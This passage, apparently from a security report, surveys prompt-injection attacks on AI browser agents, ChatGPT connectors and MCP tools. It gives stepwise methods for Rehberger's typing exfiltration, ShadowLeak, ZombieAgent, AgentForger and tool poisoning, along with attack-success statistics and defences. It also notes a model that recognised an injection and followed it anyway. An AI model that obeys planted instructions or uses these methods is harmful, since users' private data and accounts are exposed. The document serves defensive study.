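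Users chose which sites Claude could access, and Claude asked for confirmation before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked Claude from financial, adult and piracy sites, gave it new standing instructions about sensitive data, and began testing classifiers to detect suspicious instructions. The attack tests ran in an experimental autonomous mode that skipped most confirmations, so they don't show how many attacks an attentive user would have stopped.

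Anthropic separately tested four browser-specific attacks. These included text hidden in a tab's title or a web address, and invisible form fields like those Liao and colleagues had used against the academic agent SeeAct a year earlier. The defences cut these attacks' success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent without complete protection would ever be a good idea. He acknowledged that Anthropic did not recommend the autonomous mode. His criticism is fair for an extension that reads email, since an attacker can easily send the same message to thousands of people.

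In November 2025 Anthropic reported results against a more persistent automated attacker, which combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the August defences lowered the attack success rate only from 13.8% to 10.8%, while improved defences lowered it to 1.9%. With the new Opus 4.5, the rate was 8.0% with no defences, 7.6% with the August defences and 1.4% with the improved ones.

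Anthropic had trained the model on simulated web pages containing prompt injections, rewarding it for refusing to follow them, and had improved the classifiers that scan web content before Claude acts on it. Anthropic opened the extension to all Max plan subscribers but wrote that even a 1% attack success rate was a "meaningful risk".

### What the later rates mean

Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks gave a less comforting picture of the same model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

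1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% in ten attempts and over 99% in 100. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that some of the attacker's goals are much harder to reach than others. For the easier goals, an attacker who keeps trying will usually succeed.

In 2026 the rates fell further. Attackers hijacked the browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards engaged, according to a VentureBeat headline about results for Opus 4.8, released in May. Anthropic gives a rate below 0.08% for that model in the extension's current configuration, on an internal test that combines known techniques. By July, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, The Decoder reported. Anthropic's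 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a further improvement.

Part of this progress came from tests that had become too easy. When Anthropic later released the extension to all paying users as Claude in Chrome, it retired the test it had first developed for the pilot. None of that test's attacks still worked on its newest models, even without the classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results on a harder replacement, with attacks from professional red teamers. Opus 4.5 with the strongest defences of November 2025 had an attack success rate of 16.7% on this new test.

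| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Public competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
| Anthropic's browser test of November 2025, improved defences | 1.4% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Anthropic's harder browser test of 2026, defences of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, 100 attempts | 63% |

The two browser tests are not perfectly comparable, because in the later one Anthropic also graded attacks differently and let the model reason at length. Still, the jump from 1.4% to 16.7% resembles the one the government testers found in January 2025. In both cases, stronger attacks revealed weaknesses that the earlier test had missed.

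Newer models did much better on the harder test. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time with no added defences and never with all of them. Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 0.3% of the time with all the defences, and Anthropic judged the successful ones low severity. These results are good evidence of improvement, though future attackers will again be able to study the defences.

Anthropic has published more prompt injection results than its competitors. A VentureBeat comparison from the time of Opus 4.8 found results for four kinds of Claude agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card gave one score, for known attacks that arrive through connected services, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. Claude's failures are therefore better documented than those of other agents, which may be no safer.

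Users of the pilot had to approve Claude's risky actions. In the general release, a classifier instead compares each action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match, although users can still choose to approve actions themselves. This may well be safer in practice because people tire of approving requests, but an attacker who gets past the classifier may face no human check.

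### A forged click

Claude for Chrome can also be hijacked in ways that injection rates don't measure. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that the firm Manifold Security reported in July 2026. The extension had nine built-in tasks that began when the user clicked. It did not check whether the click was real, so another extension could forge one with six lines of code. Claude would then read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or Calendar.

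The attacker first has to get a malicious extension onto the user's browser, which is harder than sending an email. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who had let Claude act without asking, because the reading then happened silently. Training the model against injections would not fix the flaw, because the task looks as if it came from the user, so the missing check belongs in the software around the model.

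## OpenAI: Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, three months after the launch of Claude computer use. At first, only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, could use it. Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's machines, so the company could decide when the agent had to stop and when the user had to watch.

The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for the launch, groups the risks into three classes: harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and hostile websites. It lists prompt injection as the risk from hostile websites and describes several layers of defence against it.

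### Operator's defences

OpenAI trained the model to ignore injected instructions and to ask for confirmation before an action with outside effects, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Confirmations were mainly meant to catch the model's own mistakes. When OpenAI tested the model without protections on 100 typical requests, it made 13 errors. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced this risk by about 90%.

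On 607 test tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it (its recall). The tasks came from OpenAI's own list of risky actions, so the score doesn't measure how Operator handles harmful actions missing from that list.

Operator was meant to refuse some tasks, including bank transactions and high-stakes decisions such as whether to accept a job applicant. In a test, it refused 94% of such requests. On email and other sensitive sites, a feature called watch mode paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page, but the user still had to notice any attack.

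The last layer was an injection monitor, a separate model that watched the screen and paused Operator when it detected a possible injection. OpenAI tested it on 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions. The monitor caught 99% of them, missing one borderline case that did not work on Operator. Its warnings were correct 90% of the time.

Precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where injections are rare. The monitor wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If one screen in 10,000 contained an injection, users would see roughly 34 false alarms for every real one. People who see mostly false alarms learn to dismiss all alarms. Willison (2025) described an early false alarm in which Operator paused because the words "I can assist with any user request" appeared on the screen.

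OpenAI could update the monitor without retraining the agent. After one red-teaming session turned up new attacks, it raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day.

### What the injection tests measured

OpenAI tested the model itself on 31 injection scenarios. With no mitigations, the attacks succeeded 62% of the time. Adding warnings to the model's standing instructions lowered the rate to 47%, and the final model failed 23% of the time. OpenAI's staff reviewed the remaining failures and found only one truly concerning, which the monitor caught.

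Every scenario had worked against some earlier version of the model. The scenarios are a fair test of whether OpenAI had fixed known problems, but a poor guide to how the model would handle new attacks, as the US government's test of Claude showed that same month.

In May 2025 OpenAI replaced Operator's model with one based on o3, its reasoning model. OpenAI (2025) reported a success rate of 20% on the same scenarios, down from 23%, a difference of about one scenario out of 31. The new model asked for confirmation more reliably, in 94% of the cases that needed it and in every financial transaction tested. OpenAI left the monitor unchanged and called it the "primary layer of defense".

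### A leak without a submit button

Rehberger, who had hijacked Claude computer use in October 2024, tested Operator and published his results in February 2025 in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*. In his tests, Operator followed links readily and usually asked for confirmation before submitting a form, but hardly ever asked before typing. So he built a web page with a text box that sent text to his server as Operator typed it, with no button to click.

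The attack worked as follows:

1. The user has logged in to the discussion site Hacker News in Operator's browser. They ask Operator to look into an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. Strangers can open issues on most projects there.
2. The attacker has written the issue as a small programming problem. Solving it requires the email address from the user's Hacker News profile and a linked tool for combining pieces of text.
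3. Operator opens the tool, which is the attacker's page.
4. It goes to the user's profile, which it can see because the user is logged in, and copies the private email address.
5. It returns to the attacker's page and enters the address in the text box. The page sends the address to the attacker immediately.

Operator never reached a step it recognised as a submission, so no confirmation prompt appeared. The same method extracted a home address and phone number from Booking.com. Rehberger gave no success rate, but wrote that the demonstrations worked "quite reliably" until about a week before he published.

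He had less success when he tried to change a user's account. When an attack directed Operator to click an "Update" button, Operator nearly always requested confirmation. One early attack did change his GitHub status, but he could not repeat it. Confirmations therefore gave substantial protection against the actions OpenAI had planned for.

A defence that guards the final click has to identify that click, but whoever builds the web page decides which action is final. A page can send data when the visitor presses a button, types a letter or opens an address, so an attacker who controls the page can attach the harmful effect to whichever action the agent treats as harmless. Willison, in *ChatGPT Operator*, also worried that Operator kept users logged in between sessions by default, which left more private pages within an attacker's reach.

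Rehberger observed that the defences usually took effect only at the last moment, after the hijacking had succeeded. By then Operator had opened the private page and was sending the data to the attacker. Stopping it at that point still helps, but the defence then depends entirely on recognising one step.

The monitor caught some of his attempts, but when he waited a few days and tried again with reworded instructions, the attack often worked. He reported it to OpenAI about three weeks before publishing, and it stopped working about two weeks after his report. OpenAI had updated the monitor in a day during its own testing, but an outside report evidently took longer to have an effect.

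### ChatGPT agent

In March 2025 OpenAI made Operator's model available to developers. It warned that a successful injection could then do more damage, because developers might let the model control a local operating system instead of an isolated browser. On 17 July it merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for several minutes and then writes a report.

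ChatGPT agent also had a terminal for running code and connectors for accessing accounts such as Google Drive. Operator had to visit a site to find private data, possibly while the user watched, but ChatGPT agent could read the data directly through a connector. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledged that prompt injections could have a greater impact than in earlier products because the agent had more tools at once.

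OpenAI kept confirmations, watch mode and automated monitoring, and added two restrictions. The terminal could fetch only images and certain datasets from the internet, which made it harder for attackers to send data out through it. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user between conversations, so that attackers could not use prompt injection to steal those facts.

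The system card reports how often the model resisted different kinds of injection, without the other defences:

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) | Original Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser, synthetic pages | 99.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
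| Theft of data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

The 99.5% figure is the least informative because it comes from artificial examples. The visual browser scenarios came from red teaming, and in those the model did worst on the most serious attacks. It failed a third of the tests in which an attacker tried to make it fetch private data and send it elsewhere, as Rehberger had made Operator do. ChatGPT agent did slightly worse on both data theft tests than the o3 version of Operator it replaced. OpenAI was therefore giving the agent access to more private data even though its model was no better at protecting it, and was relying on the surrounding safeguards to compensate.

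### The government's exploit chain

CAISI, the US government centre that had tested Claude in January, received early access to ChatGPT agent and attacked the released product. This time it could look for weaknesses in the whole system, including the ordinary software around the model.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent. Its team at first thought the product's design kept attackers from exploiting either one, but then got past the protections by combining the vulnerabilities with an agent hijacking. The full attack succeeded about half the time. It would have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

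OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of the report. It published no technical description of them, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the work but refers readers to the companies for details, so outsiders cannot check how much of the attack depended on the hijacking.

Even so, the case shows why testing a model and its software separately can miss a serious attack. A software tester might dismiss a flaw because no outsider can reach it, but a hijacked agent already has access and can exploit the flaw on the outsider's behalf. CAISI's staff also used ChatGPT agent to help find the vulnerabilities.

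### ShadowLeak

The connectors soon attracted their own attacks. In June 2025, a month before ChatGPT agent launched, the security firm Radware found that a single email could make Deep Research steal from a user's Gmail account. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes the method:

1. The attacker sends an email that looks like routine office business. It contains instructions for an AI assistant, which the attacker can hide in tiny or white text.
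2. The user asks Deep Research for a report on the day's emails.
3. Deep Research reads the attacker's email along with the others. The instructions direct it to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox.
4. It adds these details to the end of a web address that supposedly belongs to a staff directory, and opens it.
5. The attacker owns the site and reads the details in its log of requested addresses.

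ShadowLeak required no click from the user and showed them nothing unusual. Most earlier attacks of this kind leaked data when the user's own device loaded an image. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers made the request that leaked the data, so a company monitoring its own network would have no record of the theft.

Radware's first attempts failed. Deep Research treated a plain request to send personal data as malicious, and disguising it as the user's own request did not help. The researchers then studied which tools the agent had, partly by asking it and partly by reading its displayed reasoning. When they named the browsing tool in the email and told the agent to retry failed requests, the attack worked some of the time.

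The agent still would not put readable personal data into a web address, so the researchers falsely presented encoding the data as a security measure. The model then encoded the name and address itself. The software that opened the link had its own safeguard, but it received only a string of letters and numbers and could not recognise the data as private.

Radware, which sells protection for AI agents, reported a 100% success rate in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes the same email and gives a rate of 50%. Radware used several versions of the email and sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report, which may explain the gap.

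According to Radware, OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* reports that the researchers found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

### ZombieAgent

OpenAI responded by preventing ChatGPT from building or changing web addresses. ChatGPT could still open an address exactly as supplied, but according to *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), it could no longer add a name or other user data to one.

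Radware got past this restriction in September. In *ZombieAgent*, the attacker supplies a separate, complete address for each letter and digit. To leak a name, ChatGPT opens the address for the name's first letter, then the one for its second, and so on. No address contains private data, but the attacker can read the name from the order of the visits.

Requests can arrive out of order, so Radware also made a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. With 26 letters and 10 digits, a text of *b* characters needs

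26*b* + 10*b* = 36*b* addresses,

or 720 for a text of 20 characters. That is a long list for a person to write, but a short program can produce it.

The researchers also made the attack persist. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory after using a connector in the same chat, but not from using a connector after using memory. If a user shared a file containing the attacker's instructions, ChatGPT could save them to its memory. Before answering each later message, it would open the attacker's latest email and follow the instructions in it. Another version collected addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server could send each contact the same malicious email.

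Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated both ideas on their test applications in 2023. Radware made them work on a product with hundreds of millions of users, despite defences OpenAI had built to stop them. OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December, almost twelve weeks after Radware's first report.

In January 2026 OpenAI described a stronger defence in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*. A separate program, with no access to users' conversations, crawls the public web and records the addresses it finds. ChatGPT can automatically open an address on that list, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. For any other address, it must look for a different source or show the user a warning. OpenAI rejected a simpler list of trusted websites because many of them can redirect visitors to untrusted ones.

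This would stop ShadowLeak, whose address contained the stolen data, and it makes ZombieAgent harder. But an attacker can still send a message through the choice of which public page to open. If the attacker has *N* listed pages to choose from, each visit can carry up to

log₂ *N* bits

of information. With 36 pages, that is about 5 bits, enough for one letter or digit. With 4,096 pages it is 12 bits, so the attacker needs fewer visits to steal the same data.

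Rehberger made a similar point in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* on Embrace The Red. He had described the trick of using one address per letter in 2023, and noted that many blogs already have 36 listed pages. He suggested preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make it harder to spell out a word with repeated letters. He still considered OpenAI's defence a significant improvement.

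By March 2026 OpenAI had less confidence in detecting malicious text. It argued that filters on incoming content usually miss well-developed injections, because recognising one is as hard as "detecting a lie". Its newer safeguard checks whether an action would send a third party something ChatGPT learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the action. This addresses the weakness Rehberger had found in Operator more directly than confirmation before a click, because it checks where the data is going, but it still has to cover every route by which data can leave.

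In November 2026 researchers found another such route, through ChatGPT's previews of HTML, the code for web pages. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes how specially written content could leak chats even in Lockdown Mode, a setting with tighter restrictions. OpenAI has patched the flaw.

### AgentForger

In June 2026 the security firm Zenity found a way to create a malicious agent from scratch instead of hijacking an existing one. Its target was Workspace Agents, a ChatGPT feature that lets employees build agents by describing what they want. These agents can use connected email, chat and file storage, and can run on a schedule. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* describes how one link could exploit the builder:

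1. The attacker sends an employee a link to the genuine ChatGPT website, with instructions for the agent builder written into the address.
2. The employee clicks while logged in to ChatGPT. The builder opens and immediately submits the instructions as if the employee had typed them.
3. The builder creates an agent and gives it the accounts that the employee had already connected. It needs no new permission to use them.
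4. Following the instructions, it changes the Outlook setting that requires approval for sensitive actions, so that the agent never has to ask.
5. It publishes the agent, schedules it to run every five minutes and starts a first run.
6. From then on the agent checks the employee's inbox for emails from the attacker, carries out the orders in them and emails back the results.

The attack works only if an employee has access to Workspace Agents, has connected at least one account and clicks the link. ShadowLeak needed no click, but it stole data only when the user asked for a report. A forged agent keeps working after the employee closes the page.

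In *AgentForger Part 2*, Zenity tested what such an agent could do. The agent mapped an organisation's staff and projects, found confidential board papers and salary data, and retrieved a password from Slack. It also messaged colleagues from the employee's Teams account with a link to a fake login page. Zenity staged these demonstrations, but the agent used the same connections that make the product useful to an office.

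AgentForger adapts cross-site request forgery, an older web attack in which a link makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. As with the forged click in Claude for Chrome, training the model to resist injections would not have helped, because the builder received the attacker's words as if the user had written them.

OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after Zenity reported it. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), OpenAI removed the part of the web address that carried the instructions. This repair was much simpler than the defences against leaking data through links, because those defences had to let ChatGPT keep browsing.

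The second cause Zenity had identified was that written instructions could switch off the approvals meant to restrain an agent. Removing the link feature closes one way of delivering such instructions, but to protect the approvals, OpenAI would have to keep the approval setting out of the builder's control and require the user to change it by hand.

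## The Model Context Protocol and poisoned tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced a month after Claude computer use, gives an agent another way to act. To send an email, for example, the agent can call a program instead of finding and clicking a "send" button. Anyone can write such a program, and any agent that supports MCP can use it. This makes MCP useful, but it also lets attackers write programs for agents to use.

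### How a tool reaches the model

MCP has three parts. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. A server is a program that offers tools, which are functions such as reading a file or searching a mailbox. The host runs a separate client to connect to each server. Despite the name, people install most servers on their own computers, as Willison (2025) explains in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*.

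Without a shared standard, connecting 10 applications to 20 services could take 200 separate pieces of software, one for each pair. A shared standard reduces this to 30, because each application and each service needs to support it only once.

A tool call works as follows:

1. The client sends the server a request for its list of tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that lists the tool's inputs.
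3. The user makes a request. The host sends it to the model along with the descriptions of every connected tool.
4. The model chooses a tool and fills in its inputs.
5. The host may ask the user to approve the call. The client then passes it to the server, which runs the tool.
6. The host adds the result to the model's context, and the model answers or calls another tool.

The model relies on tool descriptions to identify what each tool is for. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports that MCP sets no limit on the descriptions' length or content, and that the software kits developers use to build agents copy them word for word into the model's context. Whoever writes a server can therefore put text in that context before the user asks for anything. Hosts often place this text in the system prompt, next to the developer's own instructions.

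### The calculator that asks for private files

On 1 April 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer described how to abuse this in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025). They called the attack tool poisoning and demonstrated it on Cursor with a tool that adds two numbers:

1. The user installs the attacker's server, which appears to offer only simple addition.
2. Besides the two numbers, the tool takes a third input, a "side note". In the description, the attacker claims that the tool will fail unless this note contains the contents of two private files. One holds Cursor's MCP settings, which often include passwords for other services. The other is the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers.
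3. The attacker also directs the model to explain the arithmetic at length and not to mention the files.
4. The user asks for a sum. The model reads both files and copies them into the note.
5. Cursor asks the user to approve the call, but its window shows a shortened version that hides the stolen text.
6. The server receives the files and returns the correct sum.

The function only performs addition, so a reviewer looking for malicious operations in the code would find none. The user's approval did not help either, because the user could not see what they were approving.

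Beurer-Kellner and Fischer also described two related attacks, one of which is the **rug pull**. The server presents a harmless tool description until the user approves it, then replaces it with a poisoned one. Some hosts showed descriptions at installation but did not notify users of later changes.

In **shadowing**, one server's description changes how the model uses another server's tools. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to their own calculator, whose description contained a false technical rule that all email had to go to a certain address. Cursor then sent the user's email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack did not require the user to use the calculator.

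A second demonstration from the same firm, which Willison recounts, combined the two. A tool offering a "fact of the day" changed its description after the user had approved it. When the user next sent a WhatsApp message, the model changed the recipient and added the user's message history after a long run of spaces. Cursor hid its horizontal scroll bar, so the stolen history was off-screen in the approval window.

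Invariant Labs, which sold security tools for agents, demonstrated that the attacks were possible on a popular product but did not report how often they succeeded.

In May, *Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025), from the security firm CyberArk, described attacks that left the tool's description clean and altered other parts of its schema. Cursor rejected an instruction in the field that gives an input's data type. An instruction in the list of required inputs influenced the model, but Cursor blocked the resulting call. An instruction in an invented extra field worked. When an input's name referred to the contents of the SSH key, the model fetched the key without any further instruction.

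A tool's output can also carry instructions. In another of Kosman's tests, the calculator returned a fake error message that asked for the key. The model fetched the key with a different tool and tried again, and the calculator returned the right answer. In a version with a weather tool, the fake error came from an outside website. The tool's description and code were both clean, and the attacker could have the website return normal responses during testing.

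Zhan and colleagues had already tested instructions in tool output with InjecAgent in 2024. Because attacks can arrive through tool output, a host cannot protect its users just by checking tool descriptions when they install a server.

### From demonstrations to incidents

Three later cases became standard examples of MCP's dangers, although only one was an actual theft and none involved a poisoned description.

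The first, from May 2025, was another Invariant Labs demonstration. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, in *MCP Tools*, describe how it worked:

1. A developer connects an agent to their GitHub account, which contains both public and private code.
2. The attacker opens an issue in the public project. It asks for information about the project's author and claims that the author does not care about privacy.
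3. The developer asks the agent to look at the open issues.
4. The agent reads the attacker's issue, searches the private projects, and collects what it finds there, such as personal data or salary information.
5. It proposes adding this information to the public project, where anyone can read it.

If the developer had set the host to always allow these tools, nobody had to approve any step. GitHub's server worked as designed, and its tool descriptions were accurate. This was ordinary indirect prompt injection, much like Rehberger's attack on Operator through a GitHub issue three months earlier. MCP made the attack easier by giving the agent direct access to the private projects.

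The second case was a real theft, which researchers discovered in September 2025. A software package posing as an MCP server for the email service Postmark was secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. Earlier versions had been harmless. The package's own code copied the emails, so the attacker did not need to deceive a model. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, puts supply-chain attacks like this in a separate category from tool poisoning, according to mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026*.

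The third case involved flaws in Anthropic's own MCP server for Git, a program for tracking changes to code. Researchers disclosed in January 2026 that the server did not properly check the file paths and command options it received, so an injection could get the agent to supply malicious ones. The US government's testers had similarly used a hijacking to reach software flaws in ChatGPT agent.

| Case | How the attacker gets in | What has to be fixed |
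|---|---|---|
| Poisoned calculator | Text in a tool's description | How the host and model treat descriptions |
| GitHub issue | Text in data that an honest tool returns | How much the agent can reach while reading strangers' text |
| Postmark package | Malicious code that the user installs | How users and package stores vet software |
| Anthropic's Git server | Unchecked inputs, which an injection can supply | The server's code |

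A model that never followed an injection would stop the first two attacks but not the Postmark package. It would block one route to the flaws in the Git server without fixing them.

Most of the officially recorded problems with MCP are ordinary software flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws and confirmed that 24 concerned MCP, as of February 2026. Most of the 24 let an attacker run commands or reach files outside the permitted folder. One, in a connection program called mcp-remote, let a malicious server run any code on the user's computer directly, without having to manipulate a model. The catalogue is a poor guide to how common injection is, because a model's tendency to follow planted text rarely gets an entry.

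### How often models follow a poisoned tool

The first large test of tool poisoning came in August 2025. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each test they added one poisoned tool, gave the model a harmless request and recorded which tool it called. An attack counted as successful only if the model used one of the legitimate tools to do harm. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, but its breakdown adds up to 1,497.

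Across 20 models and settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, with a high of 72.8% against OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective attacks left the user's task in place and changed one detail, such as the recipient of an email. Models hardly ever refused, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. When attacks failed, the model had usually just ignored the planted text.

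Wang and colleagues also moved InjecAgent's attacks from tool output into tool descriptions. Against Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a small model, with reasoning switched on, the moved attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, while attacks written for descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time. A command in a tool's output arrives while the model is working and looks like the next step. A description is in the context from the start, so the attacker also has to specify when to act and give a plausible reason. The comparison shows that a test of attacks in output is a poor guide to attacks in descriptions, and vice versa, but it does not prove that either is more dangerous than the other.

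Wrapping the instruction in an "important" tag, as Invariant Labs had done, also made most models slightly easier to fool. But with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the tag lowered the success rate of the altered-detail attacks from 47.7% to 6.4%, possibly because the model had learned to associate the tag with attacks.

An attacker can also automate the search for effective wording. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks in which the model reads the poisoned tool's description but never calls that tool. The description instead directs the model to call a legitimate but powerful tool. One language model writes several versions of the planted text, a second judges whether each version looks malicious, and a third tries each one out on sample requests. The first model then uses the results to write better versions.

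Let *S* be the planted text, *T* the set of honest tools, *k*(*S*) the poisoned tool and *g* the tool the attacker wants the model to call. For sample requests *q*₁ to *q*ₘ and a trial model *E*, the search looks for the text that maximises

(1/*m*) Σᵢ **1**[*E*(*q*ᵢ, *T* ∪ {*k*(*S*)}) = *g*]

The bracket equals 1 when the trial model calls *g* and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of requests that the attacker redirects. Versions that look malicious lose points.

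The highest success rate was 84.2%, against GPT-3.5 Turbo, up from 48.2% for the handwritten attacks in MCPTox. This figure needs caution because the model was already old and the earlier paper had reported success rates of only 1.2% to 6.8% for the same type of attack on it. The success rate against DeepSeek-V3 rose from 44.8% to 78.4%, a more convincing result because the starting rate agrees with the earlier paper. Automation barely helped against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and automated attacks on Qwen3-8B without reasoning succeeded only 7.4% of the time.

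Both papers found that more capable models were often easier to hijack. Newer results don't fit that pattern so well. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models with 45 attacks in 12 software set-ups, 11 of them kits for building agents. They let the tools run and planted a secret file to see whether it reached their own server. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs, but the rate depended heavily on the model:

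| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted the attacks much better than its older ones, but Mistral's newer, larger models did worse, so capability alone does not explain the differences. The most plausible explanation is that the companies differed in how much they trained their models to resist such attacks. In four of the ten attacks that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, the model correctly described the text as a prompt injection and then followed it anyway.

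Only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks delivered the secret to the researchers' server. This count understates the danger because in about half of the successes, the model called a dummy tool on the attacker's own server, which recorded the call but forwarded nothing. In a real attack, the attacker would already have the call's contents.

The choice of software kit made little difference to how often attacks succeeded. The rate was between 23.4% and 26.1% in nine of the 12 set-ups, and none checked tool descriptions for instructions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it will not load two tools with the same name and some of the attacks copied a legitimate tool's name.

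All the models faced the same attacks, most of them adapted from published techniques. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that similar attacks may have been in some models' training data. The 0.4% rate for Fable 5 is therefore a poor guide to how well attacks written for that model would work, and the low rate in the US government's first test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a poor guide in the same way.

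### What scans of public servers found

These tests measure what happens after a user has installed a poisoned tool. Scans of public servers give some idea of how likely a user is to install one, but their results vary widely.

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six public registries, the catalogues where people find servers to install. They identified 833 with exploitable code flaws but only 18 with suspicious descriptions. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers in MCP's official registry and found no poisoned descriptions.

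Differences between the scanners probably explain much of the disagreement. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple one that looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%), mostly because they told the model to use a different tool. A scanner that makes such mistakes could report poisoning in 5.5% of servers even if there were none. Kraishan's scanner, by contrast, would miss disguised instructions. It flagged no descriptions, so there were no hits to check by hand. Undisguised poisoning like that in the published demonstrations still appears to be very rare in the official registry.

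Estimates of how common ordinary flaws are depend just as much on method. Beretta and colleagues cite a March 2025 analysis in which 43% of tested servers let attackers run commands. Kraishan's scanner flagged this flaw in 1.06% of servers, but a manual check of a sample found that only about one in six of those warnings was correct, which lowers the estimate to 0.18%. The most common serious problem was a server left open to the network without proper access control, which affected an estimated 6.8% of servers.

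Some dangers appear only when an agent combines tools, so a scan that judges each tool separately would miss them. One tool that writes files and another that runs them may each be acceptable, but together they let an attacker write a program and start it. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) looked for such combinations among 90,200 tools on 10,121 servers and produced 27,123 reports. The researchers checked a sample of 150 reports and confirmed 124 in an isolated test environment.

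The conditions for a rug pull are also common. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version in the official registry, 40.6% had at some point changed their description or destination while keeping the same name and identifiers. Kraishan found that 370 had moved to a different host computer. Most of these moves were probably routine, but users who had already installed the servers got no notice, and the registry has nothing to distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool descriptions, so nobody can use it to check whether one has changed.

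### What the maintainers changed and what they left to others

The maintainers of MCP have worked mainly on access control. In March 2025, they revised the specification to add a standard way for servers to check who is connecting. In June, they required clients to state which server an access token is meant for, so that a malicious server could not obtain a token intended for a different server. These changes help against stolen credentials, but a poisoned tool uses access that the user has already granted.

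The March revision also let servers label their tools, for example as read-only or destructive. A malicious server can mislabel its tools, so clients must not rely on labels from servers they don't trust.

For tool calls, the specification relies on the host and its user. In the wording Willison quoted in April 2025, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call. "Should" is a recommendation in a technical standard, but Willison urged developers to treat it as a "must", which is a requirement.

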